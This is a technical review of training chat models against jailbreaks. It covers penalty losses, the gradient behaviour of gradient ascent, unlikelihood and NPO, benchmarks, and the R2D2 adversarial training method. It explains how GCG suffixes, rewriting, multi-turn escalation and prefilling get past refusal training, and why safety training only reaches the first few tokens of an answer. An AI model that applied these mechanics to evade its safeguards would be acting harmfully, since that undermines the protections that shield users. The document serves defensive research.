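# Training chat models against jailbreaks by penalising harmful responses: methods and side effects

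## Background: refusals, jailbreaks and the idea of penalising harmful answers

A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a chat model give a harmful answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Developers defend against jailbreaks with filters around the model and with further training of the model itself. Some training methods penalise harmful answers by raising the loss when the model assigns them a high probability, so training lowers that probability. Researchers usually add two other terms to the loss, one that raises the probability of a refusal and one that keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. Most published tests of these methods use open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems, which are much larger.

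### How a model assigns probability to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole response y of T tokens is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

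Training uses the negative logarithm of this product, −log P(y | x), which is a sum of one term per token. The probability of a whole response is tiny even for predictable text. A 100-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is about 1.1 in this example. A high perplexity on harmful answers means that the model has become unlikely to write them.

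Refusal training makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with written refusals and adjust the model's weights to lower −log P(refusal | request). Other methods train on preferences between answers, favouring refusals over compliant ones. Because the probabilities of all possible first tokens sum to one, raising the probability of openings such as "I cannot" lowers the combined probability of all others, including "Sure".

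Much of the effect of safety training is limited to the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and it began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because a model that has only learned to predict text will continue a refusal once one has started. When Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models token by token on harmful answers, their predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on.

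They trace this to the training data, because nobody naturally writes a demonstration in which an assistant gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. Reinforcement learning does not make up for this, because it scores the model's own outputs. Once nearly all of those begin with a refusal, there are hardly any harmful continuations left to penalise.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Split a harmful answer into its opening and the rest:

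P(harmful answer | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

Suppose refusal training cuts the first factor, the probability of the opening, from 0.5 to 0.001 but doesn't change the second, the probability of the rest given that opening. The harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely, but if anything restores the opening, the model is as likely to continue with the rest as it was before training.

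### The attacks used as tests

Some attacks search automatically for text that gets the model to comply. The best known is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, raises the probability of a chosen compliant reply. The attacker needs the model's weights for this, though a string found on one model can be tried on another. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts the time GCG takes at 20 minutes for a single test case on a 7-billion-parameter model. AutoDAN, another automated attack, evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm.

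Rewriting attacks use a second language model to rephrase the request, read the target's reply and try again, often with a third model scoring each attempt. PAIR is the usual example. The attacker only needs to be able to send messages to the target, and the resulting prompts are readable prose.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anyone can do this with an open model, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it. In the split above, prefilling sets the first factor to one, so the attack's success depends on the second. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate on safety-trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

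Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation, typically moving from innocuous questions to harmful ones. Studies cited in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) report average success rates of 84 to 94% for such escalation. Conversation history can also make a model less compliant. Jordan asked nine commercial models for contentious opinions about institutions, either directly or after the model had refused a larger version of the same request. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of direct requests and 65.8% of those that followed a refusal, while compliance by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Because these were requests for opinions, not dangerous instructions, the results are limited evidence about jailbreaks. They do show that single-prompt tests, which make up the standard benchmarks, miss the effect of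 earlier turns on compliance.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though each attack did poorly against at least one model.

### Why penalise the answer

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to recognise them however they are disguised. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the disguises vary far more than the answers do. A string of optimised tokens looks nothing like a fictional framing, but if both are used to ask how to make a bomb, the harmful answers contain much the same steps. It may therefore be easier to make the model unlikely to give those steps than to anticipate every way of asking for them.

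Their results with refusals alone illustrate the problem. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on refusals to 100 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary dialogues, and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the dialogues only. Adding the refusals reduced attack success on those 100 requests from 63% to 25% when they were asked plainly, but only from 83% to 82% under GCG and from 96% to 86% under prefilling.

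If the loss covers more than the opening of an answer, a penalty can also affect later parts that refusal training barely changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence that this helps. It compares direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and widens the gap between them, with a staged version of DPO. On average, the staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, and the resulting models resisted prefilling better.

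The case for penalising harmful answers rests on two assumptions. The first is that training against a sample of harmful answers also suppresses those absent from training, which is necessary because nobody can list them all. Zhang and colleagues report that this happens. They also report that harmful answers cluster together in the model's internal representations, which may explain it. The second assumption is that training can make harmful text less likely without doing the same to harmless text that resembles it. This looks shakier, since a locksmith's manual and a burglar's share most of their vocabulary. Some harmful requests also have no common set of steps, and the attacks that still succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' tests often involved open-ended writing, such as a post arguing that a group of people is a burden on the economy.

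### The three-part objective

With a, b and c as weights chosen by the developer, the training loss has this skeleton:

L = a · L_away + b · L_toward + c · L_retain

The away loss lowers the probability of a given harmful response, and the toward loss raises the probability of a refusal or other safe response to the same kind of request. Both names come from Mazeika and colleagues. The retain loss is computed on harmless data and keeps the model useful. Papers also call it a utility, maintaining or supervised fine-tuning loss. An invented example shows the data each loss uses.

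| Term | Request | Response in the training data | Effect on that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | How can I get into my neighbour's house while they are on holiday? | A compliant answer describing a way in | Makes it less probable |
| Toward | How can I get into my neighbour's house while they are on holiday? | "I can't help with entering someone else's home. If you are locked out of your own, a locksmith can help." | Makes it more probable |
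| Retain | How do I choose a lock for my front door? | An ordinary, helpful comparison of locks | Keeps it probable |

Each term compensates for a weakness in the others. The away loss makes one harmful text less likely but does not specify what should become more likely instead, which could be gibberish or the same harmful advice in other words. The toward loss specifies the replacement. But a model trained only on harmful requests may start to refuse everything, so Zhang and colleagues mixed 1,000 ordinary dialogues with their 100 harmful requests.

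Having all three terms does not guarantee a good balance. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with an away, a toward and a retain loss. At early checkpoints, a fixed set of GCG attacks never succeeded against the model, but it also refused, wholly or in part, every safe prompt in a standard test.

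### Measuring robustness

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts whose output a grader judges harmful. The grader may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both measure it accurately. Published comparisons often violate at least one of these conditions.

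Measured attack success depends partly on the number of attempts. Many papers count an attack as successful on a request if any of K tries succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% in 90 tries. They also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, without a jailbreak. One of their graders, a model that scores how useful each answer is, found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. A model that rarely gives harmful answers can therefore still produce one over repeated tries, and a test with one answer per request will usually miss this.

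The choice of grader can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested translating requests into languages with little training data. This succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without refusal phrases counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time under the usefulness grader. On one target model, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English.

One of the two graders that recur in the literature comes from HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues' collection of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. The grader is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model, which they use for most of the text answers. They count a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if, for example, the malicious code would not run. This separates a model's willingness from its skill, but it does not measure whether the answer would help anyone do harm.

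*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) addresses that gap with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden prompts with a graded score. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 responses, matching refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on this scale, while the HarmBench and StrongREJECT graders were both off by only about 0.01 on average. StrongREJECT does not measure rare expertise, because its designers chose questions that a person with internet access could answer within an hour.

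### Measuring what the defence costs

Over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, must be measured separately from harmfulness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a harmfulness grader misses it, because the grader correctly labels a refusal to a harmless question as safe. The usual test is XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Its prompts are short, single-turn English questions, so it misses over-refusal in longer exchanges and other languages, and Röttger, Kirk and colleagues warn that a good score proves little. XSTest has also become easy for recent commercial models. The six that Jordan screened refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its safe prompts, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% on a newer set called FalseReject. Many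 studies detect refusals by matching phrases, which can mistake an answer that opens with an apology for a refusal.

Three other benchmarks test whether the model can still do ordinary tasks. MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced it, estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%. MMLU does not measure the quality of written answers, and Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of its questions contain errors.

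MT-Bench tests conversation. The model answers a set of multi-turn prompts, and a stronger model rates the replies from 1 to 10. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), strong judge models agree with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another. However, the scores depend on which model is the judge. Zhang and colleagues got lower scores than earlier papers and attributed this to GPT-4o's stricter marking.

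HellaSwag is a test of common sense in which a model must choose the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the passages or replaced them with filler text, and about 68% of model predictions stayed the same. So a model could lose some of its ability to follow a passage and still keep most of its HellaSwag score.

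## The penalty term: its forms, its gradient and how it fails

Gradient ascent, unlikelihood and negative preference optimisation (NPO) are three common forms of the penalty term. They differ in how strongly they push down the probability of a harmful response as it becomes less likely, and gradient ascent never stops pushing. Used alone, none of them makes a refusal much more likely if it was unlikely to begin with.

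### Three formulas

Let p = P(y | x) be the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer y after a prompt x. Let p_ref be the probability that a reference model, a frozen copy of the model saved before this training began, assigns to the same answer, and let r = p / p_ref.

| Form | Loss to minimise | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | log p | None |
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | 0 |
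| NPO | (2/β) log(1 + r^β) | 0 |

Gradient ascent, the simplest form of the penalty term, reverses the sign of the ordinary prediction loss, −log p. Researchers use it mostly for unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls gradient-based methods of this kind the most direct and widely used approach to unlearning in language models. The reasoning is that raising the loss on some training examples should roughly undo the effect of training on them. Much of the evidence about penalty terms comes from unlearning experiments, where the unwanted text is often a private fact rather than a harmful instruction.

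Unlikelihood training was first developed to reduce repetitive text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, studied a language model that always picked its most likely next token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. To the usual loss on the correct next token, they added the penalty −log(1 − p) for tokens that had already appeared in the context, where p is the probability the model gives the token. In a second version, the model wrote its own continuation and they penalised tokens in repeated phrases. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind reduced the repetition substantially.

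Both versions penalise one token at a time. In the first, the correct next token is also known, so every penalty comes with a replacement for the penalised token. Welleck and colleagues mention that He and Glass had used a related method, negative training, to stop dialogue models from giving malicious replies, so the idea of penalising harmful answers is about as old as the formula. Here "unlikelihood" means −log(1 − p), though some later papers use the word for any loss that makes a text less likely.

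*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposed NPO as a replacement for gradient ascent. The NPO loss is the DPO loss without the term for the preferred answer. The constant β sets how quickly the penalty weakens as the harmful answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. As β approaches zero, the NPO gradient becomes that of gradient ascent.

### How hard each formula pushes

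Training moves the model's weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. The gradients of all three losses are multiples of ∇log p, the direction that raises log p fastest. For gradient ascent, the multiple is 1, because the loss is log p itself. For unlikelihood, the chain rule and the identity ∇p = p ∇log p give

∇[−log(1 − p)] = ∇p / (1 − p) = [p / (1 − p)] ∇log p

For NPO, p_ref is a constant, so ∇log r = ∇log p and

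∇[(2/β) log(1 + r^β)] = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] ∇log p

The table gives these multiples for a single token that starts at probability 0.6, with β = 1 for NPO.

| p | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.006 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

For one token, the gradients of the three losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. NPO's gradient starts out equal to that of gradient ascent, since r = 1 before training, and shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

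The multiple halves when r^β reaches 1/3, so how fast it fades depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, a setting used in the unlearning literature, it halves when the answer is about 59,000 times less likely than it was at the start. Because r compares probabilities for the whole answer, this amounts to an average fall of about 10% in the probability of each token for a 100-token answer.

The difference between gradient ascent and unlikelihood is clearer in the model's logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The derivative of log p with respect to the token's own logit is therefore 1 − p, so a unit step of gradient ascent lowers that logit by 1 − p, while a unit step of unlikelihood lowers it by p. Gradient ascent thus acts most strongly on tokens that the model would hardly ever write. It lowers the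 logit of a token with probability 0.9 by only 0.1, but lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.001 by 0.999.

This matters for chat models, which have usually had refusal training already. Suppose a harmful answer opens with a token at probability 0.001 and continues with tokens at 0.6. Gradient ascent lowers the logit of the opening token by 0.999 and those of the later tokens by 0.4 each. Unlikelihood, applied token by token, lowers them by 0.001 and 0.6. The unlikelihood loss therefore concentrates on the later tokens, which refusal training barely changes and which determine whether a prefilling attack works. NPO lacks this property because its multiple depends on how far the answer's probability has fallen since training began, so it starts at full strength even on an answer that was already very unlikely.

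Another variant, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's gradient-ascent term by p^α, where α is a constant. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a way to limit the excessive unlearning that gradient ascent causes. If α = 1 and the weight is held fixed during differentiation, its multiple is p, which is close to unlikelihood's multiple once the token is rare.

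### Whole answers and single tokens

In −log(1 − p), p can be the probability of a token or of a whole answer, and the choice greatly affects the size of the gradient. If a harmful answer has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.6, the whole answer has probability 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004. The factor p/(1 − p), which multiplies the gradient of log p, is then also about 0.00004. The loss is close to zero before training starts, and training hardly changes the weights.

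The per-token version sums −log(1 − p) over the 20 positions. Each token gets the multiple 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, about 41,000 times the multiple in the whole-answer version. The whole-answer version is weak even on more predictable text. It pushes as hard as gradient ascent on a 100-token answer only if the answer has a probability of 0.5, which means about 0.993 per token.

Gradient ascent doesn't have this problem. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its gradient is the sum of the tokens' gradients, each multiplied by 1. NPO avoids the problem too, since r is 1 at the start of training however long the answer is. Results from an unlikelihood loss on harmful responses are therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it used.

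The per-token version pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability, and many of those have nothing to do with harm. After "locksm", the rest of the word "locksmith" is almost certain, and so is the "of" in "instead of". At p = 0.99 the multiple is 99, although the push on the token's own logit never exceeds 1. Part of the penalty on a harmful answer therefore falls on spelling and grammar, and a retain loss has to preserve them in other text.

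### Why gradient ascent never stops

Gradient ascent minimises log p, where p is the probability of the harmful answer. This loss has no lower limit, and its gradient is not scaled down as p falls. Suppose training changes only the logit of one harmful token, with a learning rate of 1. Once the token is rare, gradient ascent lowers its logit by nearly 1 at each step, so after 1,000 steps the token's probability is around e^−1000. Unlikelihood lowers the logit by only p at each step, so after 1,000 steps the probability is still about 1/1,000. In a real network, the weights that gradient ascent keeps changing also produce every other answer, so the updates can affect those answers too.

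Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They prove a version of the contrast for logistic regression, a much simpler model, assuming the examples to be forgotten have little in common. In that setting, the distance between the trained weights and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent, but in proportion to the logarithm of that number with NPO.

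The main experiments on NPO used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented author profiles with 20 questions and answers each. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on all the profiles and then trained to forget some of them, with the aim of making it resemble a model trained only on the rest. Gradient ascent on its own moved the model briefly towards this target and then away from it. The model's usefulness on other questions quickly fell to zero, and it began to write gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the profiles, gradient ascent came closest to the target at the sixth gradient step, with or without a retain loss, and then got much worse. NPO levelled off after several passes through the data and stayed there. When the task was to forget 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed the paper's test of meaningful forgetting while preserving most of the model's usefulness.

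Stopping early can, in principle, keep gradient ascent from failing, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the best time to stop varied from case to case with no discernible pattern. Gradient ascent is also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Another option is to stop penalising the harmful text once it is unlikely enough.

A retain loss slows the collapse but doesn't give training a natural stopping point. The total loss can always fall further if the harmful answer becomes less likely, even if the model gets worse at everything else. A model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 is useless, and its prediction loss on ordinary text is about 10.4 per token. If the away and retain losses have equal weight, lowering the log-probability of harmful text by more than 10.4 per token would outweigh even a loss that high. *LLM Unlearning with LLM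 Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that the gradient-ascent term tends to dominate when combined with a retain loss.

These results are slightly less serious for jailbreak defence than for unlearning. In TOFU, gibberish is a failure because a model that had never seen the profiles would still write fluent sentences, but a developer who only wants to prevent harmful answers might accept gibberish in reply to a harmful request. In the same experiments, models also lost ability on harmless requests, which is a failure under either goal.

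### Where the probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability a harmful answer loses must go to other replies. In a simple example, the model has four possible replies to a harmful request: harmful wording A with probability 0.60, a harmful paraphrase B with 0.30, a refusal with 0.01, and everything else with 0.09. Each has its own logit. The away loss penalises only A, because A is the wording in the training data.

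A unit step of gradient ascent lowers A's logit by 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. It raises the logit of every other option by that option's own probability, so B gains 0.30, the refusal 0.01 and everything else 0.09. To get the new probabilities, multiply each old one by e to the power of its change and divide by the total:

- A: 0.60 × e^−0.40 = 0.402
- B: 0.30 × e^0.30 = 0.405
- Refusal: 0.01 × e^0.01 = 0.010
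- Everything else: 0.09 × e^0.09 = 0.098

Dividing by the total, 0.916, gives 0.44, 0.44, 0.01 and 0.11. A has lost 0.16, of which 88% has gone to B and less than 1% to the refusal. The chance of a harmful answer in either wording has fallen from 0.90 to 0.88.

Further steps make matters worse.

| Steps | A | B | Refusal | Everything else | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
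| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.007 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

After four steps the model almost never gives the penalised answer, A, but it is more likely to give a harmful answer than before training and less than half as likely to refuse. Someone who measured only A's probability would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

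The pattern follows from softmax. When training pushes one token down, the logit of each alternative rises in proportion to its current probability, so a refusal that starts at a probability of 0.01 gets almost none of the increase. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same rule for penalties in reinforcement learning.

Using another formula doesn't change this, because all three push in the same direction. Four unit steps of unlikelihood from the same starting point leave A at 0.13, B at 0.76 and the refusal at 0.009. Unlikelihood's fading penalty limits the damage but doesn't produce refusals. Penalising B as well would make B less likely, but the probability would then go mainly to the remaining answers, which together start out nine times as likely as the refusal and may include a third harmful wording.

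Adding a toward loss, −log P(refusal), changes the outcome. A unit step on this loss raises the refusal's logit by 0.99 and lowers every other response's logit by that response's probability. When this is combined with the away step, the changes to B and all other responses cancel exactly, so at this step and every later one, A's logit falls by 1 and the refusal's rises by 1. After four steps, the refusal has a probability of 0.58, A has 0.01 and B has 0.32.

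Most of this change comes from the toward loss. Without the away loss, four steps would bring the probability of the refusal to 0.56 and leave A at 0.18 and B at 0.16. In this example, the away loss mainly removes A, and it leaves B more likely than the toward loss alone would. A stronger reason to use the away loss is that it also affects the later tokens of an answer, on which resistance to prefilling depends.

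### The squeezing effect

Between the third and fourth steps in the table, A loses 0.06 while B gains 0.10. The other 0.04 comes from the refusal and everything else, neither of which the loss penalised. Ren and Sutherland, in their 2025 work on the learning dynamics of fine-tuning, called this the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an option that is already unlikely moves probability from most other options to the most likely one.

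The cause is again the softmax. *SPS* (2026) explains that a penalty on a token with negligible probability barely affects that token. The penalty mainly increases the softmax denominator by raising the dominant token's logit. This makes the dominant token more likely and nearly every other token less likely, so the text becomes less varied.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in multiclass logistic regression, so the effect isn't specific to language models. The paper argues that penalties do harm mainly when the rejected answer is already very unlikely, because suppressing it further teaches the model little and still disturbs the rest of the distribution. It proposes weakening the penalty on such answers.

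Per-token unlikelihood meets this standard because it weakens as the token's probability falls. NPO starts at full strength even on answers where squeezing is strongest, so it does not meet the standard.

In the four-option example each logit moves separately, but a real network computes all its logits from shared weights. Li and colleagues use a formula from Ren and Sutherland that separates three influences on how a training step on one answer changes the probability of another: the direct push of the loss, the similarity between the two answers as the network represents them, and the softmax. Similarity should help the defender, because penalising one harmful wording also makes similar wordings less likely. However, the softmax shifts probability to answers that were already likely, which for a harmful request are often paraphrases of the penalised one. Experiments are needed to determine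 which influence is stronger.

Li and colleagues tested this on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B. They sampled a range of answers from the original model, grouped them by probability and tracked each group during training. The most probable answers were also the closest in meaning to the penalised ones. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, these answers initially gained probability as the penalised wording lost it. The effect persisted under NPO but ended under gradient ascent because training eventually degraded the whole model.

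Two examples illustrate these outcomes. Asked about the professions of an invented author's parents, the gradient-ascent model repeated "always" over and over. The NPO model was trained to forget that another invented author typically writes her books in English. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied that she mainly writes in English. A metric based on the exact wording would count the fact as mostly forgotten.

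*ReLearn* (2025) calls this sequence a seesaw. The penalty first lowers the probability of the top token and raises that of the second, which may be just as sensitive. If training continues, it suppresses one likely token after another until the probability spreads over random ones. In Llama 2, NPO led to the first stage and gradient ascent to the second. When one token held nearly all the probability from the start, as in a Gemma model, there was no strong runner-up and the probability went straight to random tokens. The second stage differs from the four-option example, where the most likely alternative keeps gaining probability. Evidently, penalties on many tokens and prompts, acting through shared weights, can also lower the probability of the dominant alternatives.

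These measurements are evidence against the idea that penalising some harmful answers automatically suppresses the rest. However, they come from small models and short factual answers, and the training offered no replacement answer. A jailbreak defence with a toward loss provides a better answer, to which probability removed from the penalised answers can move.

As a different remedy, Li and colleagues propose penalising the model's own likely answers as well as the one in the training data. One version spreads the penalty over the most probable tokens at each position. The other samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the set to be forgotten. With the second version, both the penalised answers and their likely paraphrases lost probability throughout training. The gain over NPO varied. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a combined score for forgetting and usefulness rose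 from NPO's 0.63 to 0.64 when 10% of the profiles were to be forgotten, and from 0.53 to 0.60 when 5% were.

They also tested the sampled-answer method on hazardous knowledge, which is closer to what jailbreak defences target. They trained Zephyr-7B to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. NPO cut accuracy to 27% on biology and 30% on cybersecurity, and the sampled-answer method cut it to 26% and 27%. The model's MMLU score fell from 58% to 44% with NPO and to 54% with the sampled-answer method. In this test, penalising more wordings did not do more damage to the model's general knowledge. However, the method requires sampling harmful answers from the model, and the sample can miss some wordings.

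### Damage to refusals

A penalty on one kind of text can also damage refusals that the model has already learned. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) measured this in an unlearning experiment. Small open models first learned 64 secret codes, each paired with a project identifier. Safety training then taught them to refuse requests tied to the same projects. Sweeney tried several methods of removing the codes and checked whether the refusals survived.

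The measure starts from the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a compliant reply. Sweeney rescaled this margin so that 0 is the model before the removal and 1 is a model that had the same safety training but never learned the codes. A negative score means the removal weakened the refusals. Over five trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent averaged −43.4 and NPO averaged −1.33.

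Gradient ascent also produced poor results with other loss weights and on other models. Six combinations of loss weights gave scores between −33 and −55 on the same model, and between −15 and −33 on a smaller one. A single trial on a 9-billion-parameter model gave −38.7. All the runs included retain terms for general skills and for general safety prompts, and one of the six combinations gave the safety retain term twice the weight of the gradient-ascent term.

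Sweeney offers a geometric explanation. Safety training ends near a low point of the safety loss, where the loss is almost flat. A small step in any direction therefore barely changes the loss, but larger steps raise it if the loss curves upwards in that direction. Gradient ascent takes such steps regardless of their effect on the safety loss. As Sweeney states, the argument predicts that refusals will weaken but not by how much.

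A score of −43.4 means that the refusal margin fell by about 43 times the gap between the two comparison models. If that gap was small, even a moderate fall would produce a large negative score, so the score can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers. The direction of the change and the ranking of the two methods are still clear. NPO's advantage may partly reflect a weaker effect overall, since *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* criticises NPO for weak unlearning that can leave unwanted knowledge in place.

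This experiment penalised a secret code, whereas a jailbreak defence penalises harmful answers. The safety term also used only general prompts, while Sweeney measured the damage on requests about the projects. A defence that pairs each penalised answer with a refusal to the same request protects those refusals directly, but refusals to requests outside the training data could still be damaged in the same way.

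## Training against optimised prompts: R2D2

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) combines a penalty on harmful answers with adversarial training, which alters the training inputs during training so that the current model fails on them. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in February 2024 together with HarmBench. An automated attack, GCG, keeps revising a set of harmful prompts to make them work against the current model. Each update to the model makes it less likely to comply with those prompts and more likely to refuse them.

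In an earlier experiment, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts and found little benefit. Once a model reliably refuses a prompt, it learns little from further training on it, even if a slightly different prompt would still succeed. R2D2 avoids this problem by updating the prompts as the model changes.

Adversarial training is better known from image recognition, where the attacker may change a picture only slightly and the model learns to give the same output for similar pictures. A jailbreak, however, can be any text that gets the harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training against jailbreaks as restricting what the model can output, rather than keeping its output stable when the input changes slightly. Since no pool of training prompts can cover every possible jailbreak, the defence depends heavily on how well the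 training carries over to prompts outside the pool.

### The training loop

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 test cases. Each case has a prompt x, made of a harmful request and a string of tokens that GCG can change, and a target t, the opening words of a compliant answer. In an invented example, the request asks how to get into a neighbour's house and the target is "Sure, here is how to get into the house". Each iteration has five steps:

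1. Draw eight cases at random from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each one. Each GCG step looks for a token change in x that makes the current model more likely to write t.
3. Compute the away loss and the toward loss on the eight revised cases.
4. Compute the retain loss on ordinary dialogues.
5. Add the three losses together and update the model's weights to lower the total.

The revised prompts then go back into the pool, so the next attack on the same case continues from where the last one stopped. Every 50 iterations, the program resets a random 20% of the pool, or 36 cases, and GCG starts again on those. The resets make the prompts more varied, since GCG would otherwise refine the same 180 strings for the whole run.

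Mazeika and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B this way for 500 iterations, or 4,000 draws from the pool. The base version has had no chat or refusal training. Between two resets, each case is drawn about twice on average and gets about 11 GCG steps in total.

### The losses

Let f(t | x) be the model's probability of writing the target t after the prompt x. GCG changes x to minimise −log f(t | x). The model's weights change to minimise two losses on the same cases, plus the retain loss:

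L_away = −log(1 − f(t | x))

L_toward = −log f(refusal | x)

The away loss applies the unlikelihood penalty to the string that GCG optimises the prompt to elicit. The toward loss uses the same fixed refusal for every case. The retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on UltraChat, a collection of everyday assistant dialogues. The published algorithm weights all three losses equally.

As written, f(t | x) is the probability of the whole target, so the penalty would be weak until an attack had nearly succeeded. For a 20-token target, the factor that multiplies the gradient of log f is almost zero when each token has a probability of 0.6. It reaches 0.56 once GCG has raised each token's probability to 0.95.

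Lan and colleagues, who reran R2D2 in 2026, describe an implementation that applies the penalty to each token and averages the results. In the same example, the factor for each token is 0.075 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.95 at a probability of 0.95. The model therefore also learns from attacks that have only partly worked, which probably matters when each attack runs for only five steps at a time.

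Their version also drops the penalty on a token to zero once its log-probability is below −5, a probability of about 0.7%. This changes little, because an unlikelihood penalty is almost flat by then, but training no longer pushes the token's probability down at all. They also give the away and toward losses half the weight of the retain loss. The 2024 formulas include neither the threshold nor the halved weights.

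R2D2's target is only the opening of an answer, which limits what the away loss can do. In effect, R2D2 extends ordinary refusal training to prompts that GCG has tuned to bring back compliant openings. It makes little use of an away loss's effect on the later parts of a harmful answer. The design includes no specific protection against prefilling, and the original tests did not include a prefilling attack.

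### Why the pool persists, and what the method costs

A GCG attack from scratch takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Running eight new attacks in each of 500 iterations would therefore have taken 80,000 minutes, or about 1,330 GPU-hours. The actual run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours in total.

R2D2 reduces computation by reusing old attacks. Each update changes the model only a little, so a prompt that nearly worked a few iterations ago is a much better starting point than an arbitrary string. Mazeika and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on speeding up adversarial training.

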